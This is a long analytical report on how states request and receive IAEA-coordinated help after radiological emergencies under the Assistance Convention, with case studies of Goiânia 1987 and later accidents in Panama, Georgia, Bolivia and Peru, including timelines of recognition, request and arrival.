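| Check of the request | IAEA | None |
| Assessment mission, if needed | IAEA | The requesting state must agree to receive it |
| Alert to possible helpers | IAEA | None, but national offices must pass it on |
| Offers | States with suitable teams | Whether to help, with what and on what terms |
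| Choice of offers | Requesting state | Which offers to accept |
| Assistance Action Plan | IAEA drafts, all parties sign | Each government must approve the plan |
| Activation | Assisting states | Release of the team and any travel approval still needed |

The IAEA prefers to receive requests on a form on its secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). Only competent authorities can submit the form there. Fax and telephone lines are open day and night as alternatives. The form has boxes for the kinds of help required, and space to describe the event and what the authorities have done so far. It also has a yes-or-no question on whether the request is an official one under the Assistance Convention, which should settle whether a state has invoked the treaty.

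A hospital or regional office that needs foreign help should contact its own competent authority immediately, even if it already knows a suitable specialist abroad. At their 2001 meeting, the competent authorities noted that requests sent by other routes had led to considerable delays.

The IAEA's emergency response manager checks that the request concerns a nuclear or radiological emergency and appoints an assistance officer to handle it. The officer looks for suitable capabilities in RANET. If there are none, the officer may contact states that have shown the necessary skills in exercises or earlier emergencies.

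Sometimes a government knows that it needs help but not what kind. If the situation is complex and the officer in Vienna cannot clarify the request, they may recommend starting with a fact-finding mission, which the manual classes as an assessment mission. This adds a journey, but it may prevent a larger team from arriving with the wrong equipment.

The officer then alerts the national warning points of states that may be able to help. These offices must be reachable at all times, and in some countries they belong to the police or civil defence. Austria's, for example, is in the interior ministry, while its competent authority is in the climate ministry, so an alert has to pass from one to the other before Austria can offer help. To protect confidentiality, the IAEA shares the request only with states that have registered the relevant capabilities or that the requesting state has named.

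A state that wants to help sends an offer listing the people and equipment it can send, how soon they can leave, how long they can stay, and any conditions, including payment. The officer forwards the offers, and the requesting state chooses among them.

### The Assistance Action Plan

The officer draws up the Assistance Action Plan with the governments involved. The plan describes the emergency, the tasks, the dates, the teams and their leaders, the costs and each side's responsibilities. The requesting state, every assisting state, the IAEA and any other participating international organisation must sign it, and later changes must be coordinated with all of them. A mission with four assisting states therefore needs at least six signatures, and a delay in one ministry can hold up the plan. To reduce this risk, registered states are supposed to identify in advance who has the authority to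 sign.

Information and simple advice do not require a plan, so a burns specialist can talk to the local hospital on the first day while officials are still working out the terms of a larger mission. Detailed assessments and other external based support require a plan even if nobody travels.

Under the manual's sample plan, the requesting state must arrange hotels, local transport, a translator or English-speaking counterpart, a workroom, and interviews with patients and first responders. The manual also requires the state to give the team "unfettered access" to the people, places and information necessary for the mission. A government that wants to limit access to a military site, for example, should raise this before it signs the plan.

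The sample wording would leave some gaps in legal protection. Claims would still fall under Article 10 of the Convention, which does not protect the visiting team if the requesting state has opted out of that article's main rule.

The sample clause on immunities has a similar weakness. It covers the IAEA and its officials and experts under a separate agreement on the agency's privileges, but it does not name the national teams. Team members may count as IAEA experts, but a cautious government would want the plan to make that clear. The sample does list each field team's members, which could help them meet the naming requirement in Article 8.

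### The manual's example

In the manual's fictional example, a strong source of radioactive caesium has ruptured in a town in "State E", and 75 residents need immediate medical attention. The IAEA receives the request on 29 March 2017. The IAEA and four assisting states sign the plan the same day, and State E signs on 30 March. The teams reach the town on 3 April and start work the next day.

The time to arrival is therefore five days, even though the paperwork takes only about one. State C estimates in its offer that its team will be ready in 24 hours and could arrive on 2 April, but the plan has it arriving on 3 April. State D's experts do not have to travel, but their external based support does not start until 4 April.

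The timetable the IAEA chose as a model would be slow for 75 people in urgent need of treatment, although it is invented and is not evidence of how fast real missions are. Local hospitals would have to manage the first days largely alone, perhaps with advice by telephone. The example also suggests that faster signatures alone would not save much time if the team and its equipment are not ready to leave.

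### Field teams, joint teams and help from home

Activation starts once the requesting state accepts the plan. The team leader works out what equipment, staff, vehicles and power supply the tasks require, and keeps revising this mission plan until the work is finished.

A field assistance team travels to the requesting state. In the manual's example, State A sends five people: a leader, two radiation assessors, an expert on radiation injuries and a support officer. They bring detectors, protective clothing, medical equipment and a mobile laboratory.

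When several field teams take part, they form a joint assistance team. Their leaders and an IAEA representative make up a joint command, which coordinates the foreign help but not the host's own response. The command is chaired by the assistance mission leader, whom the IAEA nominates and the parties agree on. In the example, three field teams with 15 listed members work under this command.

This keeps multiple foreign teams from measuring the same area while another goes unchecked. But it also spreads responsibility among several governments and the IAEA, which could make it harder to establish who was at fault if something goes wrong.

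External based support comes from offices, hospitals or laboratories in the assisting state. Experts there can model how contamination will spread, interpret measurements or estimate a patient's dose from a blood sample. They can support the requesting state directly or help a field team already in that state. This avoids most of the work of moving people and equipment, but someone on the scene must still take reliable measurements and, if necessary, send samples abroad.

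Field teams may not work in unsafe conditions. If a building might collapse, for instance, the mission leader has to work with the local authorities to find a safer way to do the job. The IAEA and the governments involved can each end a mission. The IAEA may do so if a danger remains unresolved or if the requesting state does not comply with the plan.

### First expenses, insurance and customs

The IAEA may pay to mobilise and deploy a mission. If it cannot pay in time, states may pay first and be reimbursed later. Neither the initial payment nor the reimbursement is guaranteed, so an assisting state needs access to emergency travel money even if it expects the IAEA to pay eventually. Article 7 of the Convention governs the remaining costs.

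In the manual's example, the IAEA pays for the deployment, and States A, B and C provide their help free. State D wants full or partial reimbursement for any specialised hospital treatment. The plan's general section on finances mentions this, but the annex on State D's help lists no special conditions. A government making a real request should make sure that the two parts agree, since hospital treatment for many patients could be expensive.

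Assisting states must insure their own people and equipment or accept the financial liability. The IAEA accepts no liability for either. Article 10 of the Convention still applies, so an assisting state may still be able to recover what it pays for an injured expert. Insurance can pay the expert while the governments settle who owes what.

The manual encourages states to obtain an ATA Carnet, an international customs document for goods that cross borders temporarily. It allows equipment into 86 countries and territories without duties or import taxes if the equipment leaves within 12 months. The Convention usually exempts the equipment from duty already, but a customs officer at a small airport may recognise a carnet more readily than a treaty article.

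The carnet works only in participating countries and only for goods that the team will take home, so it would not suit disposable gloves or medicines that the team expects to use up. It is meant to prevent delays, but it may cause them if the state does not prepare the equipment list in advance and keep it accurate.

### Reports and who may read them

The mission leader normally has one week after the assistance ends to submit an After Action Assistance Report, which describes the event, the team's work and its recommendations. The parties can agree to extend the deadline after a major emergency. Within 60 days, the IAEA produces a fuller Assistance Report covering the history of the event and its lessons. A small mission may need only the second report, and the IAEA can shorten the deadline if the assistance was limited.

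The fuller report goes only to the requesting state and the assisting parties unless they agree otherwise. If the parties involved consent, the IAEA shares it in confidence with other RANET members, after removing private or sensitive material if necessary. A public version also requires their consent. Under the sample plan, team members may not talk to the media about the mission without the requesting state's agreement and prior consultation with the IAEA.

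Like the Convention's confidentiality rule, these limits can slow learning. In 2001, officials noted that the rule could lead the IAEA to withhold important information from other states. An IAEA official replied that the agency would normally try to get the affected state's permission to release enough information to limit the harm. In 2003, the competent authorities recommended a simple way to share lessons from missions, because formal accident reports took too long.

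The sample plan lets the parties use parts of the reports to describe their own roles and share lessons, but it does not let them disclose sensitive medical or personal details. A full public account still requires the governments' consent, so the missions that outsiders can study in detail may not be typical.

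## Goiânia, 1987: the first request

In September 1987 a radiation source from an abandoned clinic contaminated parts of Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about one million people. Brazil asked the IAEA for help under the Assistance Convention, which had entered into force about seven months earlier but did not yet bind Brazil. According to the IAEA's *Goiania, ten years later* (1998), this was the first time any state had invoked the Convention.

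### A source in a junkyard

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia moved to new premises and left behind a machine for treating cancer without telling the licensing authority, Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN). The machine contained 93 grams of a soluble caesium-137 salt in a steel capsule. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) gives the source's activity as 50.9 terabecquerels, or about 51 trillion radioactive decays a second. An hour at one metre from the unshielded source could give a person a fatal dose.

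On 13 September 1987, two men who hoped to sell the metal used a wheelbarrow to take home the part that held the capsule. One of them punctured the capsule with a screwdriver. On 18 September the pieces went to a junkyard, where the manager noticed that the powder glowed blue in the dark and invited neighbours and relatives to see it. Several families took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter.

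One of the two men saw a doctor on 15 September, who diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food. By 28 September, 11 people were in hospital with what their doctors took for food poisoning or skin disease. That day the junkyard manager's wife, convinced that the powder was making her family ill, took the remains of the source by bus to the city's public health department. Meanwhile, a hospital doctor had begun to suspect that radiation had caused some of the skin injuries.

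The next morning a visiting medical physicist borrowed a detector from an office that prospected for uranium. The reading went off the scale while he was still some distance from the health department, so he assumed the detector was faulty and went back for another. He returned just in time to persuade the fire brigade not to throw the source into a river. State officials also took some persuading, and CNEN's emergency co-ordinator did not hear about the accident until about three in the afternoon.

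Four people died in late October, and 28 suffered radiation burns. CNEN checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them. Workers demolished seven houses and filled thousands of drums and boxes with waste. The clean-up lasted until March 1988.

### How long it took

According to the IAEA's report, Brazil informed the agency and asked for help "soon after" discovering the accident. EBSCO's *Radioactive Powder Injures Hundreds of Brazilians* dates the request to 1 October, though a reference article like this is weak evidence for an exact date. The date would fit the events in Goiânia, where CNEN's co-ordinator arrived just after midnight on 30 September. By three that morning he had told headquarters that the situation was critical and would need substantial resources.

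Experts had begun arriving from West Germany, the Soviet Union, the United States and elsewhere by 9 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ignorance, Negligence Blamed*. The first may have arrived several days earlier.

| Interval | Dates in 1987 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognition | 13 September to 28 or 29 September | 15 or 16 days |
| Time to request | 28 or 29 September to about 1 October | 2 or 3 days |
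| Time to arrival | About 1 October to 9 October at the latest | At most about 8 days |

Recognizing the accident therefore took more than half of the time between the accident and the first foreign help. Recognition took 10 or 11 days, counting from 18 September, when the source reached the junkyard. *The Cs-137 radiological accident in Goiânia, Brazil* (Barretto and da Fonseca, 2023) dates the alert to 19 September, which would make recognition much faster. But the IAEA's chronology is more convincing because it follows the events of 29 September almost hour by hour.

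Brazil kept asking for help after its first request. About 30 days after the accident, the government approached a Los Angeles medical centre headed by Robert Gale, a doctor known for his work after Chernobyl, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This is a new era in medicine*.

### Who sent what

*Radiation sources*, an article in the IAEA's Bulletin in late 1988, has the fullest public list of helpers. It separates the help the IAEA arranged from the help governments gave directly to Brazil.

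| Helper | Arranged by the IAEA | Given directly to Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Technical co-operation experts and dosimeters | Not applicable |
| United States | Medical experts | Other experts or equipment |
| France, West Germany, United Kingdom | Monitoring equipment | Other experts or equipment |
| Hungary, Israel, Netherlands | Monitoring equipment | None listed |
| Argentina, Soviet Union | None listed | Experts or equipment |

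The list names nine countries, four of which helped both directly and through the agency. The agency found equipment in six countries, arranged for American doctors and sent some of its own experts and dosimeters. The direct help was probably substantial too, but the article does not itemise it.

The division between the two routes was less clear in practice. Time's *Medicine* reported that George Selidovkin, a radiation specialist from Moscow who had treated victims of Chernobyl, came after an urgent plea from the IAEA. The agency's own list, however, records Soviet help as going directly to Brazil. Both accounts can be right, because the IAEA may have passed on Brazil's request and left the Soviet government to arrange the visit itself, as Article 2(6) of the Convention allows. In that case, counting only the missions that the IAEA organised would leave out help that resulted from its message.

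It is also unclear who arranged the American help. EBSCO's *Brazilian radioactive powder release* says Brazil enlisted the help of the US radiation emergency centre REAC/TS, among others. Its staff may have been the medical experts the IAEA arranged, or they may have come under a separate agreement between the two governments.

Japan is not in the Bulletin's list. The Russian edition of the IAEA's accident report records that Japan provided medical experts from an institute for hard-to-cure diseases, and labels this help "voluntary". The word could mean that the experts worked without pay, or that Japan offered them before Brazil asked, in which case they would not have been a response to Brazil's invocation of the Convention.

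Clean-up workers carried pen-shaped dosimeters, which let them read their own radiation dose during the day instead of waiting for a laboratory to develop a film badge. According to the IAEA's report, they used about 450 of these pens. France supplied 221 and the IAEA 75, together about two-thirds of the total.

### Who paid

The clearest evidence on payment concerns British equipment. On 18 November 1987 Michael Spicer, a junior energy minister, told Parliament that his department had received a request from Brazil, through the IAEA, for "a gift of radiation monitoring equipment", and that he proposed to meet it. The exchange also refers to parliamentary approval for what the minister called a new service, according to Hansard (1987), the record of British parliamentary debates.

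Brazil was thus asking for free equipment, at least from Britain, rather than a loan or help at cost. It is unclear how the other helpers divided the costs with Brazil. A government that sent a doctor for two weeks may have paid the air fare without discussing costs with Brazil.

Britain's answer came seven weeks after the accident was discovered, and the minister was still only proposing to send the equipment. Brazil may have made this request later than 1 October, so the delay may not have been Britain's. The gift would have come far too late for the first surveys of the city, but it could still have been useful for the main decontamination work, which ran from mid-November to the end of December.

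### A request from outside the treaty

The IAEA's *Brazil, Federative Republic of*, a record of the country's agreements with the agency, shows that Brazil signed the Assistance Convention on 26 September 1986, ratified it on 4 December 1990 and became bound by it on 4 January 1991. Signing a treaty of this kind signals an intention to join but does not by itself give a state the rights of a party. Brazil nevertheless made its 1987 request "under the terms of" the Convention, according to the accident report, and the IAEA regarded the response as the first test of its new role.

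Article 2(6) offers the best legal explanation, since it also covers IAEA members that are not party to the Convention, and Brazil had been a member since 1957. A treaty can give rights to an outside state if the parties intend it to, and the reference to member states suggests they did. The IAEA's actions also match the tasks in that paragraph. It supplied its own resources, passed on the request and co-ordinated part of the help.

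On this basis, only the agency had to act on the request. Even if Brazil had ratified in time, the United States would not have been obliged to reply promptly, because it did not ratify until 1988. Helpers still came, so their governments evidently did not need a binding duty to reply. The memory of Chernobyl, 17 months earlier, may have made them unusually willing.

Provisional application is another possible basis, but only if Brazil made a declaration that the IAEA's record omits. Under Article 15, a state may declare that it will apply the Convention provisionally before the treaty binds it. Such a declaration would have given Brazil much the same rights and duties as a party, including duties towards its helpers. The IAEA's record for Brazil shows only the signature and the ratification.

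Brazil could also have asked for help without the Convention. The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, gives the agency a general power to assist its members in the peaceful use of atomic energy. Some of the experts in Goiânia came through the agency's technical co-operation programme, the ordinary channel for aid and training. Article 2(6) of the Convention requires the agency to act in accordance with the Statute, so the two legal bases overlap. Help that governments gave directly needed only their consent and Brazil's.

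Which legal basis applied made little difference to whether help came, but it could have mattered a great deal if a visiting expert had injured someone. Brazil did not yet owe foreign teams the immunities in Article 8 of the Convention or the protection from claims in Article 10, but it had accepted the separate agreement on the IAEA's privileges and immunities in 1966. An American doctor travelling as an IAEA expert might have had protection under that agreement, while an Argentine specialist sent directly by Argentina would have had none from either treaty. Brazil later ratified the Convention without excluding any of its rules on immunities or claims, so both would be better protected today.

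### What Brazil's nuclear commission learned

CNEN drew up 13 lessons from the accident, which the IAEA published in its report. The most general of the several about help from abroad is that the effectiveness of international assistance depends on the receiving country's infrastructure. CNEN complained that emergency training usually assumed strong organisations working under known conditions, whereas many countries had a harsh climate, a mixture of equipment and different ways of running things. It wanted more courses in developing countries.

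The equipment problems in Goiânia show what CNEN meant. Heat and humidity disrupted several types of detector. Rain got into the telescopic arms of others, and staff dried them with a hair dryer. One kind of contamination monitor needed gas, but the lighter fuel available in Brazil was too impure and clogged it. The team used seven of these monitors and recorded five failures or repairs. A donated detector that worked well in a European laboratory would have faced the same weather and gas supply.

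Even the simple pen dosimeters needed a good deal of local support. They came from various laboratories, and a CNEN institute in Rio de Janeiro calibrated more than half of them. Every night, staff tested eight randomly chosen pens and withdrew any with an error above 20%. Moisture could discharge the pens if users were careless with the end caps. Only 262 of the 755 people in the response had previously worked or trained in radiation protection, so CNEN had to teach many of them the basics. A country without an institute able to calibrate the pens might have learned little from their readings.

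CNEN also recommended that international organisations keep a record of available radiological equipment and have a set ready to ship. The Convention's reporting duty had been in force for only a few months, and many governments had not yet joined. A record would have shortened the search for helpers, but a packed set would have saved more time because a listed instrument may be in use in a laboratory when the request arrives. CNEN also suggested regional emergency centres on every continent, which partly resemble the regional teams the IAEA later planned for ERNET.

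Customs rules were another obstacle, and CNEN wanted countries to amend them so that equipment could enter and leave more easily. The customs exemption in Article 8 did not yet bind Brazil, so earlier ratification might have removed part of the difficulty. The paperwork would have remained, and the IAEA's later advice on customs documents addresses it.

CNEN wanted specialists who would advise on decisions and take part in all the necessary work. It added pointedly that some supposedly "better" reports had come from specialists who had not participated in the response. CNEN did not say whether these specialists were foreigners. A visitor who collects data and leaves can burden a host with few staff, since somebody has to answer the visitor's questions.

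### How much the foreign help changed

According to the IAEA's report, CNEN's institutes were capable of doing what was necessary, including estimating doses, treating patients and dealing with the contamination. This judgement deserves some caution because the report relies essentially on information from experts designated by the Brazilian government, and CNEN organised the review jointly with the IAEA. According to EBSCO, critics accused CNEN of inadequate oversight and a delayed response, so it also had a reputation to defend.

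The timetable nevertheless supports the claim for the first week. By 3 October, Brazilian teams had found the main contaminated sites, evacuated their residents and flown ten of the most seriously ill patients to a naval hospital in Rio de Janeiro. That date was probably two days after the request and up to six days before the first newspaper report of foreign experts arriving. The hospital already had a ward for radiation casualties because of the emergency plan for Brazil's nuclear power plant at Angra.

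A country without such resources might have asked for help with an aerial survey, but Brazil did its own without a purpose-built system. Barretto and da Fonseca, who operated the instruments, describe how the team fixed portable detectors to the floor of a state police helicopter and borrowed a spare from the University of São Paulo. They flew over Goiânia between 7 and 9 October and found only one contaminated spot that ground teams had missed. The result helped calm fears that the whole city was contaminated. In their view, a developing country facing a similar accident would not need a heavy, sophisticated system for this task.

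Foreign supplies probably mattered more than foreign experts in the clean-up. Without the pen dosimeters from France and the IAEA, CNEN would have had about 150 for a workforce several times that size. It could have relied on film badges, but workers wore these for up to a month, so the readings would have come too late to show that someone should stop work that day. CNEN would probably still have cleaned the city, but more slowly or with higher doses to workers.

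The value of the medical aid is harder to judge. Doctors gave 46 people Prussian blue, a drug that binds caesium in the gut so that the body excretes it faster. They expected Brazil's stocks to run out, so they asked a research institute in Neuherberg, West Germany, for more. The drug was clearly useful. When one adult stopped taking it, the time his body took to clear half of the remaining caesium rose to about 100 days. If the German supply filled a real gap, it may have been the most valuable aid Brazil received, but how much of the treatment depended on it is unknown.

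The four people who died were the junkyard manager's wife, his six-year-old niece and two of his young employees. All of them came into contact with the source after it reached the junkyard on 18 September and before the authorities knew about it, so no foreign team could have undone the exposures that led to their deaths. The niece swallowed caesium while eating on 24 September, and the caesium in her body had given her an estimated dose of 4 gray by the time she died. Treatment within hours might have lowered that dose considerably. If the doctor who saw the first patient on 15 September had recognised a radiation injury, the authorities might have found the source in a garden before any of the four touched it.

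Some of the most useful foreign help had reached Brazil before the accident. A co-operation programme with the IAEA had led to new laboratories and trained Brazilian staff. One doctor had spent three months on an IAEA fellowship studying how to manage radiological accidents, finishing only months before the source went missing. He was treating patients in Goiânia on the evening of 30 September, probably the day before Brazil asked for help.

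## Later requests after accidents with radiation sources

The requests after Goiânia mostly concerned a few people, or a few dozen at most, with severe radiation injuries that few doctors know how to treat. In the four cases with the most complete dates, foreign experts arrived within about five days of the request, both before and after the IAEA set up RANET. Governments usually lost far more time before asking, either because nobody had recognised the accident or because they had not realised how serious it was.

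### Which requests count

An IAEA mission does not by itself show that a state invoked the Assistance Convention, but for six accidents the IAEA or the government concerned has stated that the request came under it. Five are the overexposure of cancer patients in Panama (2000–01), the discovery of two abandoned sources near Lia in Georgia (2001), and accidents with industrial sources at Cochabamba in Bolivia (2002) and at Chilca (2012) and Ventanilla (2014) in Peru. The sixth happened in 1997 at Lilo, a Georgian military training centre, and Georgia made a new request about it in 2016. These accidents led to at least ten requests, because governments often had to ask again when a patient needed more treatment.

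According to the IAEA's *The radiological accident in Cochabamba*, a company sent a faulty source container back to its headquarters in La Paz, about 400 km away, as cargo on a passenger bus. Passengers and employees could have received serious doses. Bolivia asked for help under the Convention, and the IAEA sent a team that included senior radiation safety specialists. Little is known about the timing of these events.

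Neither Bolivia nor Georgia had joined the Convention when it made these requests, so each had to rely on its IAEA membership, as Brazil had in 1987. This does not seem to have delayed the agency's response. Its first team for Lia left the day after Georgia's request.

Several other accidents may belong on the list. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Chilca* (2018) names eight countries where the agency gave help under the Convention and then published a report. Besides Panama and Bolivia, they are El Salvador, Israel, Belarus, Viet Nam, Iran and Peru. The accident in Peru was at Yanango, where a welder kept a radiography source in his pocket for several hours in February 1999 and lost a leg. The IAEA records that Peru asked for advice on his treatment, but does not connect that request with the Convention.

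The evidence that Chile invoked the Convention is weaker still. The IAEA, in presenting *The Radiological Accident in Nueva Aldea* (2009), its report on a 2005 accident, refers to more than 20 years of help under the Convention, but this does not show that Chile invoked it. The Chilca report's eight examples do not include the accidents in Istanbul in 1998–99 and at Samut Prakarn, Thailand, in 2000. Turkey or Thailand may still have invoked the Convention, since those were only examples.

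The IAEA's accident reports are the best evidence on these missions, but the agency writes them with the help of the state concerned and does not address questions of blame. Its information on Panama and Lia came from or through the national authorities. It is also judging its own work when it calls its response to Chilca prompt and effective. The agency produces such reports only "when feasible", so many missions have no public account, and the reports are unlikely to cover a state that asked for help and received none. The latest request among the six accidents dates from 2016, but this does not mean that requests have stopped. Indonesia, for example, may have asked for help over the caesium-137 contamination at Cikande in 2025.

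### Panama: a mistake in a computer program's input

The National Oncology Institute in Panama used blocks of shielding material to protect healthy tissue during radiotherapy. A computer program calculated how long to treat each patient, but it accepted no more than four blocks at a time. In August 2000 a doctor wanted to use five, and staff found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one.

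According to the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), at least one way of doing this made the program calculate about twice the correct treatment time, and patients were treated for that long. The program displayed no warning, and its diagram looked the same as it would have with correct data. Nobody checked the new method by hand or measured the dose in a tank of water, a standard substitute for a patient's body.

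The institute treated 28 people with prostate or cervical cancer in this way before staff discovered the error in March 2001. Some patients had already shown symptoms of overexposure, but staff had not realised how serious these were.

According to the IAEA, Panama informed the agency and asked for help under the Convention on 22 May, seven to twelve weeks after the discovery. The health minister also sought help from the Pan American Health Organization, the regional office of the World Health Organization (WHO). The IAEA assembled a team of five doctors from France, Japan, Russia and the United States, and two physicists from its own staff. A physicist from the Pan American Health Organization joined them. The team worked on the case from 26 May to 1 June.

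The physicists checked the hospital's radiation beam, reassessed the patients' doses and tested different ways of entering the blocks in the program. The doctors examined all 20 surviving patients. Eight others had already died, at least five of them probably because of the radiation. Most of the survivors' injuries were to the bowel, and the team expected about three-quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications, some of which might be fatal.

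The treatments had ended before Panama asked for help, so no foreign team could have reduced the doses. But the patients and their doctors received an independent assessment of the doses and of what to expect. Other hospitals received an explanation of the error within three months, which was useful because they might have been using the same program.

The IAEA thanked the hospitals and institutes that made their staff available, so these employers probably contributed at least the experts' working time. The acknowledgements contain no sign that anyone charged Panama.

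### Lia: two hot objects in the snow

At about six in the evening on 2 December 2001, three men collecting firewood in a Georgian forest found two metal cylinders on a path. The snow around them had melted and the wet soil was steaming. The men lit a fire, put the cylinders behind their backs and spent the night there. Within about three and a half hours they began to feel sick and vomit.

The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014) traces the cylinders to Soviet generators that used the heat of strontium-90 to make electricity. Eight of these generators had powered a radio link between a hydroelectric station and another under construction. When construction stopped, the generators were left unsupervised, and by the end of the 1990s somebody had taken them apart. Spending an hour one metre from an unshielded source was enough to cause radiation sickness.

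One of the men saw a village doctor two days later but did not mention the hot objects, and the doctor suspected poisoning. On 22 December the families told the police about the men's symptoms, and the police advised them to go to hospital. Doctors in the city of Zugdidi diagnosed acute radiation syndrome, the illness caused by a large radiation dose to much of the body.

Georgian officials tried to reach the sources the next day, but the road was impassable. They succeeded on 29 December and filmed the site. The government asked the IAEA for help on 4 January 2002, and the agency's first mission began the following day.

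The first team, which stayed until 11 January, advised on the patients' treatment and briefed 18 Georgian doctors who were screening people in the area. The doctors found no radiation injuries among about 300 residents. IAEA experts set out for the sources with Georgian specialists on 6 January, but the weather forced them back.

A second team arrived on 27 January to help with the recovery. Georgians did most of the planning. Experts from the country's Institute of Physics and environment ministry had a 5.5-tonne lead container built, adapted an old army truck to carry it, and had long steel tongs made so that nobody would have to stand close to the sources. They trained 26 soldiers and arranged food, fuel and shelter for about 50 people. The IAEA supplied personal dosimeters and checked the plan against international safety standards. The Georgians safely recovered both sources on 2 February,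 29 days after the request.

The recovery probably did not have to take place in winter. During the first mission, officials worried that worsening weather might make them lose the sources. In its report, however, the IAEA concluded that the sources were too far from any village to endanger residents. Georgia could have marked the area, warned people and waited until spring or summer. It went ahead because fear was growing in the region.

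The first team had thought it appropriate to keep treating the patients in Tbilisi and believed none was in danger of dying. By the end of January, the second team strongly supported the local doctors' wish to send the two worst-injured men abroad. Radiation burns can go through a quiet phase before they get worse, so a team that visits only once, early on, may underestimate them.

Georgia asked for treatment abroad on 31 January. On 21 February one man entered a specialised hospital in Moscow and another entered the Percy military hospital near Paris. The man in Paris had repeated skin grafts and went home in March 2003. The man in Moscow, who also had tuberculosis, died in May 2004 after several of his organs failed. The third man had milder injuries and had left hospital in Tbilisi in January 2002.

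The IAEA thanked France and Russia for their support under the Convention, so the two countries probably paid for much of the treatment. Georgia provided the soldiers, and its plan for recovering the sources cost little by international standards.

### Chilca: three requests for one patient

On the night of 11 January 2012, three workers were inspecting pipe welds at Chilca in Peru. Their camera pushed a small iridium-192 source through a flexible tube to the weld, where its radiation made an image on film. The source should have returned to its shielded container after each exposure, but it stuck in the tube, and the crew made 97 exposures without checking. The worker who positioned the tube repeatedly touched the end containing the source.

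He noticed the problem at about 02:20, after finishing the work, and soon began to vomit. A local medical service sent him home with a suspected stomach problem. His employer did not realise that radiation had injured the crew until 15 January, when a red patch appeared on his left index finger. The company telephoned the Peruvian Institute of Nuclear Energy (IPEN), the national regulator, that evening.

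IPEN reported the accident to the IAEA on 19 January, and the agency offered help the same day. Peru made a formal request on 20 January. Two French doctors and an IAEA mission leader arrived in Lima on 22 January.

One of their main tasks was to establish how much radiation the worker had received. His personal dosimeter suggested about 7 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) to the whole body, which did not fit his symptoms. One doctor took blood samples to France the day after arriving. A laboratory there counted damaged chromosomes in the blood cells and estimated an average dose of about 1.9 gray, with far more to the hands. The result, ready on 28 January, helped the doctors judge how badly his bone marrow would be affected.

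The samples might not have needed to travel so far. Peru had experts in this test but could not prepare the blood cultures itself. A network of Latin American laboratories had rehearsed for such an accident in 2009–10, but nobody activated it. The airlines also wanted proof that the samples were not hazardous, and the IAEA recommended arranging such paperwork in advance.

The visiting team advised Peru to move the worker to a specialised hospital by the first week of February. IPEN made a second request on 1 February, and the IAEA asked other states for a hospital and money. The Percy hospital offered a place on 2 February, and the United States offered to fund the treatment on 3 February. All sides put an Assistance Action Plan into effect that day, and the worker reached France on 6 February.

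Five days is very fast for an international hospital transfer, but the IAEA acknowledges that the search for money delayed it, because the worker's health insurance did not cover treatment abroad. The delay was probably short, since only 11 days passed between the first team's departure from Peru and the patient's arrival in France, though even a few days can matter when tissue is dying.

French surgeons grafted skin onto his hands and removed the tip of the injured index finger. They also injected stem cells grown from his brother's bone marrow to help the wounds heal. He went home in May with good use of his hands. The IAEA describes this stage of the treatment very positively.

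By December 2012 the injuries had returned. Peruvian doctors consulted French and IAEA specialists, but Peru did not make a third request until 18 May 2013. Chile offered free treatment on 20 June, and France sent doctors to work with the Chilean team. The worker first entered hospital in Santiago on 17 July. On 7 August surgeons amputated parts of three fingers and began a new series of stem cell injections. A month later his wounds had healed and he felt no pain.

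Several governments shared the cost of treating one man. The plan for his treatment in France set out what the IAEA, France, Peru and the United States would each pay. A third state paid for most or all of that treatment, an arrangement that Article 7 of the Convention does not mention. This worked well, but it depended on an offer that no government had a duty to make.

### Ventanilla: a slower request two years later

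Peru had a similar accident on 14 February 2014, at a chemical plant in Ventanilla. A worker hung the tube around his neck and put the end in his vest pocket, unaware that the iridium source was still inside. His dosimeter sounded an alarm, but the plant was too noisy for him to hear it. By one estimate, he was exposed to the source for about 34 minutes before he noticed. His company notified the authorities about two hours after the accident.

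This time Peru took almost ten weeks to ask for help, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Ventanilla*. Peru reported the accident to the IAEA on 5 March, and the agency asked for more information because of the possible health effects. Peru did not tell the agency about the worker's condition until 23 April. The IAEA then offered help, and Peru made a formal request the next day.

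Peru had recognised the accident at once but underestimated its severity, and the low dose estimates may have contributed to the delay. Peruvian experts had put the dose to the worker's skin at 12 to 24 gray. Specialists from Brazil, France and the IAEA, who arrived on 29 April, thought the dose was more likely to be about 100 gray or higher, because a smaller dose would not explain the dead tissue on his hip.

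The delay probably made the injury worse. The IAEA concluded that surgery and stem cell treatment before the tissue died would have significantly reduced the pain, the risk of infection and the time in hospital. Doctors could no longer do this by the time the patient reached a naval hospital in Rio de Janeiro on 21 July, six weeks after Peru's second request. They still achieved a good result. He went home in November and was in good health three years later.

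Help from within the region worked better than it had at Chilca. Argentina's nuclear regulator received a blood sample five days before the French laboratory did, and their estimates of the whole-body dose were almost the same, 0.72 and 0.76 gray. Brazil, which had asked for help in 1987, treated the patient at no cost to him or Peru.

### How long each stage took

The table covers the first request after each accident, except at Lilo, where it covers the new request of 2016. A dash means there is no firm date from which to calculate the interval.

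| Accident | Party to the Convention when it asked | Time to recognition | Time to request | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama, 2000–01 | Yes | 6 to 8 months | 7 to 12 weeks | About 4 days |
| Lia, Georgia, 2001–02 | No | 20 days | 13 days | 1 day |
| Cochabamba, Bolivia, 2002 | No | – | – | – |
| Chilca, Peru, 2012 | Yes | 4 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| Ventanilla, Peru, 2014 | Yes | About an hour | 69 days | 5 days |
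| Lilo, Georgia, 2016 request | No | – | – | – |

Some of these figures depend on a choice of dates. For Panama, the count starts when staff adopted the new method. For Chilca, it ends on the day the company realised that the workers had received high doses, although the crew had found the stuck source within hours. The IAEA's report puts the delay in recognising the accident at six days, although its chronology supports four, and it misprints the year of some of the treatment in Chile. For Ventanilla, the IAEA gives both 28 and 29 April as the start of the mission.

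Recognition was the longest interval in a narrow majority of cases. It took longest in Panama and at Lia, as it had at Goiânia, while the request took longest in the two later Peruvian cases. If the IAEA's figure of six days for Chilca is right, recognition took longest there too. Arrival never took the longest.

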